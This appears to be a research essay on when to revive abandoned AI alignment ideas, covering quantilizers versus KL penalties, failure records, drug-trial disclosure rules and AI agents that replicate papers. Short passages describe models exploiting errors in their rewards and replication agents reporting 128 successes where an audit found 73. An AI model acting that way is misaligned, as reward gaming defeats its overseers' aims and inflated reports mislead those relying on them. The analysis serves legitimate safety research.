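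The KL divergence is an average over all answers, so penalising it does not guarantee, as a quantilizer does, that no answer becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. Without that guarantee, the penalty also lacks the quantilizer's limit on expected harm. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence from its baseline of ln 100, or about 4.6, and can raise the chance of a disastrous answer from one in a million to at most 0.01%. Another system with the same divergence could raise it to about 38% if it left the relative chances of all other answers unchanged.

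Training would not necessarily produce such a system. With a penalty of β times the divergence, the ideal result of training is a model in which *P*(*a*) is proportional to

*B*(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β),

where *r*(*a*) is the reward. The disastrous answer reaches 38% if its reward is higher than that of the other answers by about 13β. So the penalty protects well against a small error in the rewards and badly against a large one, which is the case that quantilizers were meant for. Developers could restore a fixed limit by capping the rewards. To match the quantilizer's factor of 100, the gap between the highest and lowest reward would have to be no more than about 4.6β.

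### The forum list of abandoned ideas

The comparison between quantilizers and the KL penalty comes up in a forum thread where someone asked which alignment ideas researchers had more or less abandoned. The list included quantilizers, microscope AI (learning from what is inside a trained model instead of letting it act), and market making, a variant of debate. It also included cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI is unsure what a person wants and learns this by working with them.

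Another participant asked whether "abandoned" meant that researchers had been right to drop these ideas or only that they had dropped them. The person who made the list meant only the second. The thread therefore contained no judgement on whether the ideas worked, though a hurried reader could easily think it did.

Participants didn't agree on what had been abandoned either. One said market making was no more abandoned than debate, since all such methods are hard to get working. Two others defended microscope AI, and one of them expected developers to return to it when training became dangerous. One contributor agreed that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was largely abandoned. They still thought it was basically the right idea, but hard to protect against mistaken assumptions about people. This was one of the few comments to give a technical reason.

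The thread records the recollections of a few people who chose to reply, so we can't use it to judge how much work was going on. The 2025 shallow review is better evidence of that, though its numbers are small. It listed four pieces of work on *mild optimisation*, the family of ideas that includes quantilizers, and five on assistance games, which grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

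One participant described the KL penalty as a more elegant version of quantilization that the field had adopted by accident. He said developers used it because models produced mush without it. The two methods are related, but the mathematics above shows that the penalty is weaker in the way that matters most for safety. Its adoption was also only partly accidental. When Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise text in 2020, they said the penalty also kept the summaries close to those on which the reward model had been trained. A model that strays beyond them may exploit errors in its rewards, much as Taylor had feared.

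His second example was *myopia*, the idea of training an AI to care only about the near future so that it has less reason to seek influence over the world. Developers often reward a model for a single reply and then start afresh, which has roughly this effect. He thought they did so mainly because it is hard to tell which of many earlier replies led to a good result. He wasn't sure that companies still trained models this way.

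He also saw the danger of reviving an idea without its original purpose. Developers can train a model in several stages and measure the penalty at each stage against the previous stage's model, so that small permitted changes add up to a large one. The text would still read well, so a team that used the penalty only to prevent incoherent text would have no reason to notice that it had lost most of the protection.

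## How to weigh a past failure, and what better records would do

A funder can't tell which abandoned ideas to try again just from a list like the one in that forum thread. She also has to estimate how likely each idea was to fail at the time even if it was a good one.

Suppose she thinks an approach has a 40% chance of being workable, meaning that it can succeed under the right conditions. Then she learns that a team once tried it and failed. By Bayes' rule,

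new odds = old odds × *P*(failure if workable) / *P*(failure if unworkable).

An unworkable approach always fails, so the last term is 1. The old odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If a workable approach would have succeeded 70% of the time under the team's conditions, it would have failed 30% of the time. The odds then fall to 0.2, and her estimate drops from 40% to about 17%. But if the team had so little computing power that even a workable approach would have succeeded only 10% of the time, the odds fall only to 0.6, and her estimate to 37.5%.

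The cause of a failure also affects when to try again. At 37.5%, another attempt under the same poor conditions has less than a 4% chance of success (0.375 × 0.1). If the computing power is now available and the success rate is back at 70%, the chance is about 26%. If an approach never had a fair test, she should keep it on file but usually wait for the missing condition before funding it again.

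Further failures count for less when they share a cause.

| Chance that a workable approach would have succeeded | Estimate after one failure | Estimate after five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, independently for each team | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10%, independently for each team | 37.5% | 28% |
| 10%, but the same for all teams at once | 37.5% | 37.5% |

In the last row, 10% is the chance that the tools all five teams shared were good enough, so the last four failures add no further evidence. Many real cases probably lie between the last two rows.

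### What a usable record contains

To make this estimate, a funder needs to know what the team tried, what means it had, what it thinks went wrong, and what result would justify another attempt. A record of Bernard Widrow's failed attempts to train multilayer neural networks could have been four lines long:

- Tried: networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections.
- Means: one university group, with the computers of the early 1960s.
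- Suspected cause: no way to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to an error.
- Try again if: somebody finds a way to work that out.

Anyone who read this would have known why back-propagation mattered. But the suspected cause was only part of the problem, because computing power and data were also missing. Someone therefore has to update a record when a new attempt fails for a new reason. The debate researchers' account of obfuscated arguments comes close to this standard.

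In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) designed a stricter format for AI research agents to record failures. Whoever records a failure has to choose from fixed lists whether the code or the method failed; whether the failure is local, limited to certain conditions, or general; and whether the next team should retry, change the method, narrow the claim, or give up. This makes it harder to write something vague like "it didn't work out".

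Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, suggests a simpler division into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. By Bayes' rule, a flawed experiment should hardly change the estimate, while a sound one that found nothing should lower it a lot.

A team should also keep its raw logs. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), automated checkers that could read a run's logs found nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted. A later reader with the logs can look for causes that the team didn't think of.

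### People often misjudge the cause

The suspected cause of a failure is the most useful part of its record and probably the least reliable. Some of the best evidence for this comes from psychology, where a large project failed to reproduce most of the published results it tested. Some of the original researchers had objected to the replication designs before anyone collected data, so bad designs may have caused the failures.

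*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur, Baranski et al., 2020) tested whether replications had failed because their designs were flawed. The team took ten replications that the original researchers had objected to, only one of which had found a statistically significant effect. They revised the designs, had experts review them, and ran the studies again. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.05 with the revised designs, and 0.04 with the unrevised ones. Revising the designs made almost no difference, so the original effects were probably much smaller than reported, or absent.

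The objectors in *Many Labs 5* were defending their own findings, so disinterested experts might do better. But the people who know most about a failed approach have usually worked on it. Suppose the funder gives a team's excuse only a 50% chance of being right. A workable approach would have failed 90% of the time if the excuse is right and 30% if it is wrong, which averages to 60%. Her estimate is then about 29%, instead of the 37.5% she would reach by accepting the excuse fully.

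It may help if someone outside the team writes the record. *Good Saves*, an article on training emergency doctors, describes an experiment by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach in which people learned less from their own failures than from other people's. The psychologists suspected that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-image. In Wang's system, a separate agent writes each record from the code and logs after the attempt is over.

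AI agents also misjudge why they failed. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), researchers damaged the records that agents used to learn from their failures. A detector found the agents blaming unreliable output in 79% of cases, and in 13% when the records were intact. The agents then wrote themselves rules about distrusting logs, but the rules didn't help on later tasks.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a flat learning curve can come from a weak hypothesis, a badly chosen evaluation or a programming mistake, and proposes that agents generate several explanations before acting on one. Human teams could do the same and write down how likely they think each explanation is. The funder could then average over the explanations, as in the 29% example.

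### What happened when the US required companies to report

Most teams have little reason to write any of this down, but a regulator can require it. A US rule that took effect in 2017 made drug companies publish trial results within a one-year deadline or face penalties, even for drugs that never won approval. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared companies' trials before and after the rule.

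The rule did make more failures public. The share of phase II trials with published results two years after completion rose from 68% to 78%. For unsuccessful trials it rose from 60% to 75%, and for successful ones from 85% to 92%.

Drug development also slowed after the rule. The median phase II trial took about 900 days, up from about 700. The share of phase I trials that led to another trial of the same drug within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years averaged fewer than four active sites, down from about eight.

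Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from their rivals. Their model shows why waiting can be profitable. Suppose two companies have similar drugs, each with a 30% chance of success. There is a 50% chance that the drugs will succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. Each trial costs $20 million, and each successful drug earns $100 million, even if both succeed.

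A company that starts a drug trial now can expect to make $10 million. If it waits and a rival's drug fails, the company's chance of success drops to 15%, so it skips the trial and saves the cost. If the rival's drug succeeds, the company's chance rises to 65%, and a trial is worth $45 million on average. The rival has a 30% chance of success, so waiting is worth $13.5 million, or about $12 million if the delay costs a tenth of the value. If the rival kept its result secret, waiting would be worth $9 million, so the company would start now.

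The data fit this explanation fairly well. After 2017, but not before, companies completed trials more slowly and opened fewer sites when more trials of related drugs were finished but unreported. Sponsors outside industry raised their two-year reporting rate from about 20% to about 60%, but their trials slowed much less, so extra paperwork is unlikely to explain the delay. The pandemic doesn't explain it either, since the pattern remains when the researchers exclude everything after March 2020. But this is still a comparison of two periods, and rising costs or changes in how companies run trials could explain part of the slowdown.

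Slower trials can harm patients. In the model, full disclosure is not always best for society, because it prevents wasted trials but delays useful drugs.

Alignment teams at universities and nonprofits are probably more like the sponsors outside industry, since they gain credit by publishing first and don't compete for a market. They might report more without slowing down much. The danger is greater for an agenda with only two or three teams, where each could wait for another's result. A funder could avoid this by paying one team to go first.

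### Language models as keepers of research memory

Lee argues that it used to make sense to leave most failures unpublished, because finding a relevant one took longer than trying the idea again. Language models can now search far more text than any person could read, so that reason no longer holds. Lee adds that models trained mostly on published successes may be too optimistic about new experiments.

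This argument about the effort of reading is good but untested. Lee proposes, but has not run, an experiment in which models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials from their starting details. It would check whether records of earlier failures, with and without an analysis of their causes, improve the predictions. Lee also warns that many careless failure reports could be worse than none.

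Somebody still has to write the reports of failures and put them where a search will find them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that automated novelty checks in 2026 missed earlier work that was scattered or unindexed. Many failures in alignment are similarly hard to find, because people mention them only in forum comments or not at all.

Wang tested whether failure records help AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31.6% of a set of scientific coding tasks on its first attempt and the same share when it simply tried again. A fresh agent given one record of the failed attempt solved 36.8%. If the set had 38 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the agent with the record solved only two more.

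The result was clearer in a study of a recently proposed system of equations for waves, where agents had built up 43 records of failures and 15 of successes. Agents solved none of three new problems without any records, one with only the successes, and all three with only the failures. The records also helped on a different system of equations, where agents solved two of four problems instead of none. These numbers are tiny, but it's encouraging that the failures were more useful than the successes. Methods that had worked on simpler equations often failed on the new ones, and agents could use the failure records to see where.

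Such a memory could also make premature abandonment automatic. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system for improving online recommendations that records each failed experiment and its cause, then checks these records before proposing new experiments. If a change harmed one group of users, the system treats trying that change on that group again as high-risk. This avoids wasted experiments, but it also builds in the hot stove effect unless the system sometimes retests those combinations.

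AI tools may have the opposite weakness when people ask them to judge ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on puzzles from scientists' recent papers, and collected usable ratings from 5,259 of those scientists. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but AI judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely changed this.

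The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Scientists proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but for about 90% of those papers, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is partly because failed experiments, rejected grants and abandoned notebooks rarely end up in the training data.

The judges were older models, and the weakness seems partly fixable. A small model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time, while existing automated judges did little better than chance. A funder who screens revived ideas with an ordinary chatbot should still expect it to approve too many.

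### Do AI tools narrow what researchers explore?

An AI adviser that stays close to recent papers would be unlikely to suggest reviving an old approach. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with several agent systems and compared them with human papers on the same subjects. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out on a measure of how much texts differ in meaning. They also stayed closer to the agents' starting papers than later human work did, although the agents had been told to produce novel ideas.

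Four of the five models were small, but their size may not explain the result, because GPT-5.4, the strongest, produced the narrowest range of ideas. But Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as diverse as those of human authors. The range of ideas seems to depend on the model and on how people use it.

Evidence about science as a whole is also conflicting. Both *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cite Hao and colleagues' study of papers from 1980 to 2025. In that study, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. Most of that period predates modern language models.

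Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a change in topic diversity after 2022 in 2.5 million papers. Physics and mathematics stayed as diverse as before. Computer science had been narrowing since 2015, and if anything the narrowing slowed slightly after 2022. An apparent narrowing in biology and medicine came largely from standard passages about licences and authors' roles. However, Bao and colleagues found medicine narrowing after 2022 using abstracts, which rarely contain such passages, so the question isn't settled for medicine.

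The evidence that AI has already narrowed science is weak, but there is stronger evidence that an agent will stay close to whatever it has just read. A funder can use that tendency by giving the agent old failure records to read.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure reports | Hours of writing | A rule increased reporting, and small tests suggest that AI agents benefit |
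| Scheduled re-tests | From a few days' work to millions of dollars | Single cases, but no test of a schedule |
| Reserved funding for unfashionable approaches | Salaries for several years | Indirect, from drug development |
| AI agents that repeat old experiments | About $12 a run in one test | Direct tests on published papers, with low success rates |

Failure reports take little work to write because the team already knows most of what they should contain. Guaranteeing publication may also help. Lee cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. In that comparison, 96% of the ordinary papers had positive findings, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

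Scheduled re-tests of work on single neurons would have cost little, whereas Google's re-examination of cold fusion cost about $10 million. The nearest thing to a regular programme in machine learning is the reproducibility track that *MLRC 2026* announced for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The track accepts studies that extend old findings to new models, but it tests published claims, and most abandoned ideas have no recent claim to test.

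The case for reserved funding depends partly on how much others gain from a failure. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, linked drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that companies developed later. Most of the revenue from these later drugs traced back to candidates that had failed. In the late 1970s, for example, the Japanese company Sankyo dropped a cholesterol drug called compactin because of harmful effects. Merck developed a similar compound, which became the first approved statin in 1987.

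Frankel and colleagues also found that novel drugs led to more valuable successors, but that companies were less willing to develop them, especially where rivals were likely to share the benefit. They conclude that companies invest too little in novel drugs. This supports paying for work whose lessons go to everyone. But the study didn't test reserved funding, and it favours novel drugs, whereas an unfashionable approach is often old. A later drug's chemical resemblance to a failed one also doesn't prove that anyone learned from the failure.

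AI agents could make re-tests much cheaper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce the main result of each of 100 recent machine learning papers. A run cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. The best agent reproduced 41% of results when the researchers had released their code, data and trained models, but no agent managed more than 15% when there was no code. Many old approaches would fall into the group without code.

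A failed run is therefore weak evidence against the approach. If an agent would succeed with a workable approach 15% of the time, one failure lowers a 40% estimate only to about 36%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 12%, but ten runs of the same agent may well fail for the same reason. A confirmed success is much more informative. Someone has to check the agents' reports, though, because the agents reported 128 successes where an audit found 73, and one agent reported fewer than it had achieved.

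These figures probably understate what is now possible, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Training on the task also helps. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to direct a coding agent in reproducing figures from papers published since 1990. The model had an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor for each figure. On machine learning papers, it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks.

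A public event has shown that this can work on a large scale. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined, for a total of at most $15,000. According to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a funder shouldn't rely on a single attempt.

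People would still have to decide what a result means. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could handle the engineering but struggled to find a new approach once the evidence went against their first hypothesis.

An agent retrying an old experiment also has to decide what to change. Repeating the experiment exactly will usually reproduce the failure, because the condition it lacked is still missing. The agent needs a newer model, more data or a better tool, and would find which in the "try again if" line of the record. This suits interpretability methods, where an agent can run the old test on a new model. It is much less useful for agent foundations, where there is often no experiment to repeat.
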